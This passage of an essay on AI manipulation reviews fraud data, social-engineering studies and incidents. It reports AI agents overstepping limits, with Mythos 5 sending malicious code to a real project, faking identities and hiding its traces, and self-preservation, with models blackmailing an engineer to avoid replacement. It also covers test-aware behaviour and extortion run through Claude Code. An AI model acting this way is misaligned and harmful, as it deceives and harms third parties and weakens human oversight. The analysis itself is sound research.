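Fraud known to involve AI therefore makes up about 4% of all reported losses. Its average loss is nearly the same as that of other fraud, and so is the share that falls on older people. They lost $352 million to AI-related fraud, or 39% of the total, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. Their share of all losses was 37%, based on the $7.7 billion given in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The kinds of crime may differ more. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of the AI-related losses to investment scams. That is 71%, while investment scams account for just under half of fraud losses overall.

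The FBI has said that the AI figures may be too low. Someone who receives a fluent email usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, so a victim may not know to mention AI. SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right, but a complaint can mention AI even if AI did none of the deceiving, for instance if the scam was an investment in a non-existent AI trading program.

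The Consumer Federation of America made a much larger estimate, which tried to include unreported losses. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives the federation's total for 2025 as $148.2 billion, with $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's. Because the estimate builds on the FBI's data, it adds little to what we knew about AI's share from the FBI figures.

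These figures are strong evidence that trickery does great harm, but much weaker evidence that AI is responsible for it so far. The argument therefore also depends on what AI can do at each step of a fraud.

### The four stages of an attack

In a social engineering attack, the attacker usually researches the target, adopts a false identity, builds trust and then makes a request. The sender of a crude scam email skips the research and fits the other steps into a paragraph. A careful attack on one person used to take hours or weeks of skilled work.

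AI saves more skilled labour in researching targets than at any other stage. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Fredrik Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues tested software that searched the web for information about each target, then wrote an email to suit them. The information was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The researchers divided 101 participants into four groups and counted how many clicked a link. Generic phishing emails got 12% to click, emails by human experts 54%, fully automated ones 54%, and automated ones edited by a person 56%. With about 25 people in each group, the true rate for the fully automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 72%. Still, the gap between generic and personalised emails is too large to be due to chance, and the software achieved the higher click rate without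 human help.

In a 2025 follow-up, Reuters journalists worked with Heiding to have popular chatbots write phishing emails, and sent a selection to 108 older volunteers. The emails were not tailored to individuals, and about 11% of the volunteers clicked, close to the rate for generic emails in the earlier trial. The two groups of participants were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that researching the targets raised the earlier trial's click rate more than fluent prose did. Neither trial measured how many people would have gone on to lose money.

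The second stage is the false identity. Fraudsters use AI to make social media profiles, cloned voices, identity documents and videos, according to the FBI in KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). One common use is the "family in distress" call, in which a parent or grandparent hears what seems to be a relative begging for money. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid tested how well people recognise cloned voices in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025). When listeners compared a real recording with a clone of the same speaker, they judged that both came from the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

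People who apply for jobs under a false identity need to maintain it for months. In July 2024 the American company KnowBe4, which trains other firms' staff to spot social engineering, revealed that it had hired a North Korean operative as a software engineer. The applicant used an American's stolen identity and a stock photograph altered with AI, and passed a background check and four video interviews. The company found out only when its security software detected malware on the new employee's work laptop.

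An AI system may also hide the fact that it is an AI. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time, then say which was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of person, participants chose it 73% of the time. This matters because people draw conclusions from the belief that they are talking to a human. They may assume that someone who has written to them every evening for a month has given up those evenings and is unlikely to be doing the same with a thousand others.

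That assumption is central to the third stage, building trust, and romance fraud depends on it most. IC3 recorded $929 million in losses to romance and similar confidence scams in 2025, and many romance scams end in fake investments. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gilad Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations. They estimated that 87% of the labour was routine conversation that software could do, and found that the operations already used language models widely.

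Gressel's team then had 22 participants exchange messages for a week with a human and an AI, without knowing that one of them was a machine. The participants reported more trust in the AI. At the end of the week each partner made a harmless request, which stood in for the scammer's invitation to invest. Of the participants, 46% complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human operators'. That is a difference of only about six people, and complying didn't put anyone's savings at risk. The researchers also ran romance scam conversations through commercial safety filters, which flagged none of them. Most of a romance scam reads like an ordinary courtship, which makes this result less surprising.

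*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) suggests several reasons why a model might be good at trickery. Models have been trained on a great deal of persuasive writing and can supply obscure facts that a human liar would have to look up. They can ask questions, store the answers and use them later at a good moment. They also don't face the embarrassment or damage to reputation that discourages people from lying. Jones and Bergen add that models can produce deceptive material quickly and cheaply, which may matter even if it is no more convincing than a person's.

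AI changes the last stage, the request, the least. The fraudster still has to get money through a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange, or persuade someone to hand over a password. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with what looked like the financial officer and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes. The employee sent about HK$200 million, roughly $25 million, in 15 transfers to five bank accounts. The fraudsters used deepfakes to fake identities and gain the employee's trust, but their request was old-fashioned, and a bank or a colleague had a chance to question it at each transfer.

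### People who follow a misleading assistant

A fraudster first has to win a victim's trust, but people already bring their questions to AI assistants, so an assistant that misled its users could skip the first three stages. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would stop following an assistant that kept giving them wrong answers.

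In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. After each conversation, the students learned which answer was correct.

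On the fifth question, 95% of students switched to the assistant's answer if it had been right on all four earlier questions, and 61% did if it had been wrong on all four. The researchers had chosen questions on which students felt unsure, and calculated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

A second experiment, with 128 students, left out the correct answers. The assistant's record then made almost no difference. Students adopted its answer 90% of the time after four correct conversations and 89% after four wrong ones.

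The assistant had a harder task in the third experiment. In it, 420 students got a final question that they had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer.

| Students who gave up a correct answer after a conversation | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Told the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
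| Not told | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row is small enough to be chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people start with a lot of trust in an assistant, rather than gradually learning to trust a good one, and lose it only when something shows them that the assistant was wrong. Across all conditions, talking to the assistant changed 42% of final answers, while a bare message naming the supposedly correct option changed 17%. In a fourth experiment, students followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%.

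Even the students who noticed the errors struggled to explain them. In the first experiment, those with the consistently wrong assistant rated it as often incorrect, but thought it about as likely to be making mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. Jones and Bergen call it strategic deception when a system can give true answers but gives false ones because its instructions or rewards favour them. Unlike ordinary mistakes, which go in all directions, these false answers go in whichever direction suits the person who set the system up.

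Several features of the study made students easier to persuade. The questions were ones people tend to get wrong, nothing was at stake, and students were told not to look anything up. Students also showed signs of resisting falsehoods. In the first conversation, before the assistant had a track record, it persuaded students on questions they felt confident about 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. The advantage of truth disappeared on questions they felt unsure about, which are the ones people usually take to an assistant.

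### The software maintainer and the false identities

In all these cases, a person decided to deceive or told a model to. In July 2026, an AI agent under test began deceiving people without being told to.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times across seven models. Each agent had to obtain a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, as it usually did then. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

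Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), a news report on Anthropic's findings, describes the most serious run, which involved a public software project unrelated to the test. The instructions had mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. The model first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then submitted malicious code to the project and, posing as a human user, emailed the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. An outside developer ran some of the model's other code in isolation and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. In response, the model created a second identity and used it to vouch for the change by email and in the public discussion. According to AISI, the model also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a fresh identity. A maintainer refused the code, and the model was still pressing for approval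 when the run ended.

Nearly all of this was trickery. The agent misled people about what the code did, whether they were dealing with a human, and how many users supported the change. The repeated requests were pressure, since the maintainers could see that somebody kept asking for an answer. The second identity combined trickery and pressure, because an endorsement from another user puts some social pressure on a maintainer only if the maintainer thinks that user exists. The institute's account mentions no threats or bribes. The agent also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools, but these were attacks on software and belong in none of the three categories.

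Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had not seen social engineering of this kind against real people in any earlier incident or internal test. The institute explains the deception as a by-product of pursuing a difficult task. The faulty instructions can't be the whole cause, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly.

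It is less clear how the model's internal reasoning represented the maintainers. During the run it referred to them as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the episode in simulation for the institute (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They stopped the model just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information to its notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model increasingly answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm someone, but it attacked in every sample when they let it continue the task. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

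Anthropic's replays suggest that the timing of a warning matters. In replays that started early in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% of the time when researchers had edited its earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. In replays that started in the middle of the attack or later, reminding the model that the developers were real hardly helped, and it stopped only 5% of the time. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" builds up. This would also fit the institute's results, since its researchers stepped in when the model was about to submit the code.

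Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the episode was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and six other models in 8% or fewer. Anthropic's newer models almost never did so, but they reasoned more often that they might be being tested, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had improved or had become better at recognising tests.

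This evidence concerns the models' propensity to deceive. It is weak evidence of how well they can do it, because the deception failed and the maintainer refused the code. Supporters of the view can reply that the institute considered the margin narrow in several cases, with human vigilance rather than any technical barrier preventing the harm. The incident does extend the threat beyond the deliberate crimes counted in fraud statistics, because the researchers whose work led to the deception did not want it.

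### When people can check

The obvious objection is that people can check lies, as the clerk could by phoning the finance director.

The reply is that checking has a cost, and fraudsters can choose lies for which the cost is high. Suppose a check costs *c* and always exposes a fraud, an undetected fraud costs *L*, and a proportion *p* of requests are fraudulent. Checking is then worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L*.

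If a phone call takes €10 of the clerk's time, she should check a €38,000 payment even if only one such request in 3,800 is false. For a €40 purchase, the same call makes sense only if at least one seller in four is a fraud. Firms should therefore verify every large payment to a new account, but they cannot sensibly investigate every small request.

AI affects both sides of this calculation. It raises *p* if it leads to more attempts. It also raises *c*, because it makes the easiest checks unreliable. People have long verified callers by recognising their voices, which takes no effort. If a cloned voice can pass that test, they need a code word or a call back, which also delays honest callers.

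A check also fails if it runs through a channel that the liar controls. Arup's employee had doubts, but dropped them after a video call that the fraudsters had set up. Ringing the financial officer on a number already in the firm's records would have taken less effort than the video call and been far more reliable.

Checking works best when it doesn't depend on who is asking. The outside developer who exposed the malicious code didn't need to know that an AI had written it, because running the code in isolation showed what it did. KnowBe4's interviews and background check, which tested the applicant's identity, missed the deception that its security software caught by monitoring the laptop's activity. Payment rules that require a second approver have the same advantage if that person checks the evidence, not just the first person's signature.

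Other lies are harder to test because they concern nothing so definite. A victim of romance fraud has a false belief about somebody's feelings, and may not want to test it. Advice is also hard to test because, as Jones and colleagues point out, people mostly consult AI about things they don't already know, and the results of financial, dietary or career advice arrive late and have many causes. On political and historical questions there may never be a clear result. The students who were told the correct answer within minutes had better conditions for learning than almost any real user. Even so, about one in five gave up an answer they knew to be right on the word of an assistant that had been wrong every time.

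## The view that overt manipulation is the gravest threat

Those who think overt manipulation is the gravest threat argue that it is the hardest kind to defend against because the victim has no false belief to correct. A phone call to the finance director would expose a forged email, but it wouldn't help a clerk whose real manager is pressuring her to approve an invoice. She approves it because refusing would be worse for her than agreeing. Better information protects people from lies, and it may protect them from a hidden influence once somebody points it out, but it doesn't change the consequences of refusing.

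Pressure also works on people who are hard to fool. In December 2004 a gang held relatives of two Northern Bank officials hostage, and the two men knowingly helped the gang rob the bank's Belfast vault of £26.5 million.

### When a threat works

Let *q* be the chance that the influencer carries out the threat if the target refuses, *H* the loss the target would then suffer, and *k* the cost of complying. A target who weighs these up gives in when

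*q* × *H* > *k*.

Suppose a stranger breaks into the clerk's private email and finds that she has been interviewing with her firm's main competitor. He tells her to approve the €38,000 invoice or he will forward the messages to her director. If he did, she expects she would lose her job and about €20,000 in pay before she found another. She puts the chance that he will go through with it at 30%, so refusing has an expected cost of €6,000. If she approves the invoice, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the auditors will catch her, which would cost her €40,000, so complying has an expected cost of €4,000. She gives in, and she need not believe anything false to do so.

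She doesn't count the €38,000 because the firm would lose it, not her. A blackmailer's threat only has to outweigh what the person able to take the action would personally lose by complying, which may be far less than the total damage.

Complying doesn't always end the matter, since the stranger still has her messages. If *r* is the chance that he forwards them even after she obeys, the condition becomes

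(*q* − *r*) × *H* > *k*.

With *r* at 15%, obeying saves her an expected €3,000 and costs her €4,000, so she should refuse. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling made the general point that a threat must come with an assurance. The blackmailer must convince her both that he will act if she refuses and that he will leave her alone if she obeys.

AI could change all three quantities in the basic condition, and probably *H* the most. Finding the secret that would hurt a particular person used to require knowing them or weeks of reading, but a language model can read years of messages in minutes. Ignoring *r*, if the stranger had found a secret that would cost the clerk €40,000, she would give in at any chance above 10%, compared with 20% for the original secret.

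The effect on *q* is less certain. A human blackmailer may lose his nerve, and once the target has refused, he gains little by carrying out the threat. Someone could program an agent to publish at a deadline regardless, but this helps only if the target knows and believes it. Private details make a threat more believable. Since 2018, criminals have sent bulk emails in which they claim to have filmed the recipient through a webcam and quote one of the recipient's real passwords, taken from an old data breach. These threats are usually trickery, because no film exists.

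The influencer partly controls *k*, because he chooses what to demand. Software that can estimate how much a target could give up can keep its demand just below the point where the target would refuse.

A similar calculation applies to bribes, with a promised gain instead of a threatened loss. Guilt and authority are harder to measure in euros, but they fit the same pattern. The unpleasantness of saying no to someone's face is usually a small loss, but it is certain and immediate, so *q* is close to 1.

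### Pressure between people

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s are the best-known evidence that such small losses can be enough. Participants thought they were giving a man in another room an electric shock for each wrong answer, with the shocks rising in 15-volt steps to 450 volts. If they hesitated, the experimenter used four set phrases, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." He had no real power to penalize them for stopping, and they could keep their payment whatever they did. In the first published version, 26 of 40 participants went to 450 volts. In a later version, where the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, only about a fifth did so.

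Milgram told participants that the fake shocks were real, but this lie doesn't explain their obedience, because someone who thinks a man is in pain has more reason to stop. In 2020 Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed questionnaires from Milgram's archive and found that participants who were sure the shocks were real were more likely to defy the experimenter. The 65% obedience rate therefore includes people who suspected that nobody was getting hurt, and it overstates how many would knowingly torture a stranger.

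Jerry Burger published a partial replication of the experiment in 2009. For ethical reasons he stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the man first demands to be let out. Nearly four in five of Milgram's participants who had gone past that point had continued to the end. In Burger's main condition, 28 of 40 people (70%) were ready to carry on, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's equivalent version, a difference that could be due to chance. Burger's participants had heard or read three times that they could leave and keep their $50. When he and two colleagues later went through the recordings, they found that nobody had continued after the fourth phrase. That phrase was the most like a plain order, so blunter pressure isn't always more effective.

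In the 1950s Solomon Asch studied peer pressure. A participant sat in a group and said which of three lines matched a fourth, a task people working alone almost never got wrong. The others in the group were Asch's assistants, and in 12 of 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them in 37% of those rounds, although about a quarter never did. A single ally who gave the right answer removed most of the effect. Conformity also fell sharply when participants wrote their answers privately, which suggests that many of them knew the right answer and didn't want to disagree openly.

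Intelligence services have used overt inducements for much higher stakes. Their traditional list of reasons why people agree to spy is money, ideology, coercion and ego, or MICE. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer in debt, offered his services to the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 and received more than $2 million. In the 1950s the KGB photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, having sex with men, which was then a crime, and he spied for the Soviet Union until 1962. Both men knew they were working for the Soviet Union. Ideology is the exception, since a person who spies out of conviction may need no manipulation. Randy Burkett argued in the CIA's journal in 2013 that MICE was too crude, and that recruiters should rely more on ordinary social influences such as liking and the urge to return favours.

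Sextortion, which means threatening to publish sexual images of someone, is blackmail on a large scale. Between October 2021 and March 2023 the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations received more than 13,000 reports of criminals extorting money from minors in this way, involving at least 12,600 victims, mostly boys, and at least 20 suicides. The offender usually begins with trickery, by posing as a girl to obtain a picture. Once the threat arrives, the victim knows what is happening, but the picture is still just as harmful. Paying often brings another demand, so *r* is high and, under the condition, refusing would often be the better choice. Frightened teenagers don't do this calculation, and may think that exposure would ruin their lives.

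In June 2023 the FBI warned that offenders were using AI to turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. Offenders can use these images to blackmail victims without first tricking them or discovering a secret. The victim knows that the picture is fake, but the threat to share it still works if classmates would think it was real.

### Blackmail in staged tests

Anthropic published the best-known tests of AI blackmail in June 2025, covering 16 models across several scenarios. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the main set-up, in which researchers placed a model in a fictional company and let it read the company's email. The emails showed that the model was about to be replaced and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The model's only real options were to accept replacement or use the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5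 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

These figures measure a model's propensity to manipulate. The engineer was fictional, so the tests don't show whether a real one would have given in. The researchers had also planted the secret where the model would find it. They acknowledged that they had forced the model to choose between failure and harm, and that real deployments usually offer other options, such as raising an objection.

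It is also unclear how the models understood the situation. In one version, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the engineer in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. The results are therefore harder to dismiss as play-acting, but a model may also score low because it has recognised the test.

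Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero. In a longer version of the same research, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the original behaviour to safety training that consisted nearly entirely of ordinary chats. When given tools and a company mailbox, a model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories tend to.

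Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. Its average rate of misconduct in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well, which is encouraging because those conversations didn't resemble the tests.

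Haiku 4.5's score of zero is weak evidence, partly because it was one of two released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like those in the test. Anthropic also declined to report full results in the system card, the document that accompanied the model's release, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. "We do not trust it to be representative," the company wrote (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic didn't train later models on such scenarios, so their scores are stronger evidence, although their training data may have included descriptions of the test. The zeros also cover only Anthropic's models.

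### Extortion and an attack on a maintainer

By the summer of 2025, a criminal had used AI for real extortion. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes someone who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into organisations, steal their data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, but occasionally higher.

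The criminal gave Claude general instructions and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude then chose which data to take, sorted it by how useful it would be for extortion, used the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that appeared on their computers at start-up. The notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that grew over time. Claude also drew up "profit plans" with fallback options if a victim wouldn't pay, such as selling the data or threatening individual donors whose details were in the files.

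A sample note that Anthropic reconstructed covers every term in the threat condition. It lists the stolen files, which shows that the criminal could carry out the threat. It makes the loss vivid by listing likely consequences, from cancelled defence contracts to the closure of the business. It presents the price as a fraction of that loss and includes a promise to destroy the data after payment.

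People have written such notes for years, but usually in gangs. Anthropic thinks AI let one person do the work of a group. The company banned the accounts and began building a detector for this kind of activity. In describing the case, Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid, so the case is strong evidence that AI can prepare threats on this scale, but it doesn't show how well they worked.

The next case involved less money and much more doubt about who was responsible. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of gatekeeping. It wrote "Judge the code, not the coder" in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces. Shambaugh said the agent had tried to bully its way into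 the software by attacking his reputation.

The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously and denied ordering or reading the post. Shambaugh examines this claim in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent had worked for 59 hours without a break and produced long posts, full of factual errors, faster than a person could have written them. Its configuration file included the line "Don't stand down" but nothing malicious. But the operator could have sent it messages at any time, and nobody can verify an anonymous confession. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had been pretending to be an AI.

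*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as autonomous and calls the episode a real-world warning sign. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is more sceptical, and points out that much of the activity on a social network for AI agents turned out to be human.

The attack was a poor way to pressure Shambaugh. By publishing first, the agent used up its leverage, because the damage was already done and he had little to gain by changing his mind. The attack might have had more effect on other people. A maintainer who has seen what happened to Shambaugh may assign a higher value to *q* the next time an agent complains. The post also relied partly on trickery, because readers who believed its errors would think worse of Shambaugh than the facts warranted.

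Neither case shows an AI that decided on its own to threaten someone who then gave in. The agent that targeted software maintainers during the July 2026 security test acted without instructions to deceive, but it relied mainly on lies.

### Companion apps and attachment

Guilt is a milder form of pressure, and companion apps already use it on their customers. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp, 2025) analysed 1,200 farewells on the most-downloaded apps. In more than a third, the chatbot responded with one of six manipulative tactics. Some messages made the user feel guilty for leaving, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?", which the Harvard Gazette (2025) used as a headline. Others hinted at something the user would miss, or role-played holding the user back.

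The researchers then tested the tactics in controlled chats with about 3,300 American adults. People who received such messages stayed longer and wrote more, in some conditions up to 14 times as much as people who received a plain goodbye. That comparison exaggerates the effect, since people who get a polite reply to their goodbye presumably write very little afterwards. The researchers attributed the extra engagement to curiosity and anger more than to guilt, as users stayed to find out what the chatbot meant or to argue with it. Needy and controlling messages also made people more inclined to stop using the app.

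Yang collected public reports of stronger resistance, including AI companions that begged users not to delete them and appealed to shared experiences. In the cancellation letter experiment, Yang also tested an assistant that openly resisted the user's decision. Fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent matched what they had asked for. The open resistance therefore affected whether people acted, but did not hide from them what they were doing.

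An AI companion can only manipulate someone by threatening to leave, or by saying it will be hurt, if that person cares about it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a four-week study by the UK AI Security Institute, measured how that attachment develops. It included two trials with 3,534 British adults in total. In the longer trial, 2,028 people talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday, while the other participants did so only once.

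The researchers adjusted the AI's warmth by adding a "steering vector" to its internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Adding the vector made the model friendlier, more emotional and more likely to talk about itself, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. This let them test five levels of relationship-seeking. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics.

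At first people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the advantage had fallen to four points. Attachment, however, grew over the month. People were sadder when conversations with the warmer versions ended, by about six points on average, and most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

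At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. The odds were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, although the researchers had not assigned people to the two trials at random. About 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking version rather than politics with a cold one. A month of warm conversation had no measurable benefit for people's emotional or social health.

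The chatbots in this study didn't pressure anyone, so it shows how leverage can form but not what someone could do with it. The average differences were modest. Yet attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, close to that of typical models released in 2025, and more extreme friendliness put people off. Remembering earlier conversations made little difference. A company would therefore not need an unusually warm chatbot, or one that remembers earlier conversations, to get these effects. It might produce them just by training for what users like in a first conversation.

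### Does an AI exert social pressure?

Asch's participants conformed to other people, whose opinion of them mattered. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could have the same effect. They divided 165 people into a control group and three experimental groups, and presented 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In one experimental group, each participant joined a video call with six actors, who all gave the same answer. In the second, a robotic voice that participants took for an AI gave that answer without explanation, and in the third it added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On 12 of the dilemmas, the answer went against what most people consider right.

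The bare AI had the least influence, while the AI that gave reasons had nearly as much as the human majority. On an index where lower numbers mean more conformity, the average scores were 1.56 for the bare AI, 1.23 for the AI that gave reasons and 1.12 for the human majority. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but groups of about 40 are too small to establish that they were equal. The "AI" was a set of recordings that an experimenter played, so the study doesn't show how persuasive a real model would be.

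Participants also wrote their answers on a private form. Spoken answers differed from written ones 56% of the time in the human group, 2.6% for the AI with reasons, and 0.8% for the bare AI. The actors' overt pressure had made people say things they didn't believe. One person in the bare-AI group explained the difference: "What is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." The AI with reasons seems to have changed some people's minds, so its influence was closer to persuasion, although some participants deferred to it because they assumed it knew more about ethics than they did.

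This result counts against the simplest version of the view, in which an AI could pressure people just by disagreeing with them. A crowd of fake human accounts might pressure people more effectively, but it would have to rely on trickery to do so.

### Leverage and exposure

The participant's question is also the main objection to the whole view. Pressure requires leverage, which cleverness alone doesn't provide. *Levels of superpersuasion* argues that an AI cannot by sheer intelligence offer anyone rewards such as money, social status or exciting experiences with other people, whereas even a mediocre car salesman can offer a test drive.

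Part of this is already out of date. For some people, a chatbot provides the exciting relationship. About half of the users of Replika, a companion app, had a romantic relationship with their AI, according to earlier research by De Freitas cited in the Harvard Gazette. When Replika's maker removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many users described something like grief, and the company soon restored it for existing customers. An AI agent with access to a payment account can also offer money, and one with access to a mailbox can search it for secrets. The 2025 extortion shows that such a search works on real files, at least when a person directs it.

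The other half of the objection is that the target of a threat knows about it and has the most reason to fight it, whereas a hidden influence may never be discovered and a good lie may hold for months. In 2009 a television producer demanded $2 million from the talk-show host David Letterman to keep quiet about his affairs with members of his staff. Letterman went to the prosecutors, who arranged for him to hand over a fake cheque, and the producer went to jail. Letterman also told his audience about the affairs himself, which removed the producer's leverage because they were no longer secret.

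Few people are in Letterman's position. The more shameful the secret, the harder it is to report the threat, because reporting it means telling someone the secret. Blackmailers also no longer have to collect a cheque in person. The extortionist of 2025 asked for Bitcoin and used anonymous email addresses. Rathbun's operator ran the agent on separate accounts and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The Shamblog concludes that personalised harassment has become cheap to produce and hard to trace. Even so, Anthropic detected the extortion and Rathbun's operator eventually came forward, so anonymity and the use of several providers don't fully protect perpetrators.

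An AI agent that assigns a firm's shifts can openly reward the staff who go along with it and give the worst hours to those who don't. It acts in the firm's name, so it needs neither a secret nor an anonymous account. An employee who objects to a run of bad shifts has far less evidence to show the police than Letterman had.

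## The view that AI manipulation of every kind is overrated

The arguments that subconscious influence, trickery and overt manipulation are threats all depend on AI systems being able to change people's beliefs or behaviour enough to matter. Sceptics accept that AI can do this in experiments, some with striking results. They doubt that it happens much elsewhere, because experiments give the AI advantages it rarely has in ordinary life.

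### What the experiments found

The toughest comparison with human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues that the UK AI Security Institute released in June 2026. It compared leading models with people experienced in changing minds. In most of the study, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI that argued for the proposal, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

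| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | Extra points for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for another eight hours of coaching, where they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12.

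In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7p more than the comparison group, while those who talked to the AI gave 21p more. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that such small sums are weak evidence about real donations.

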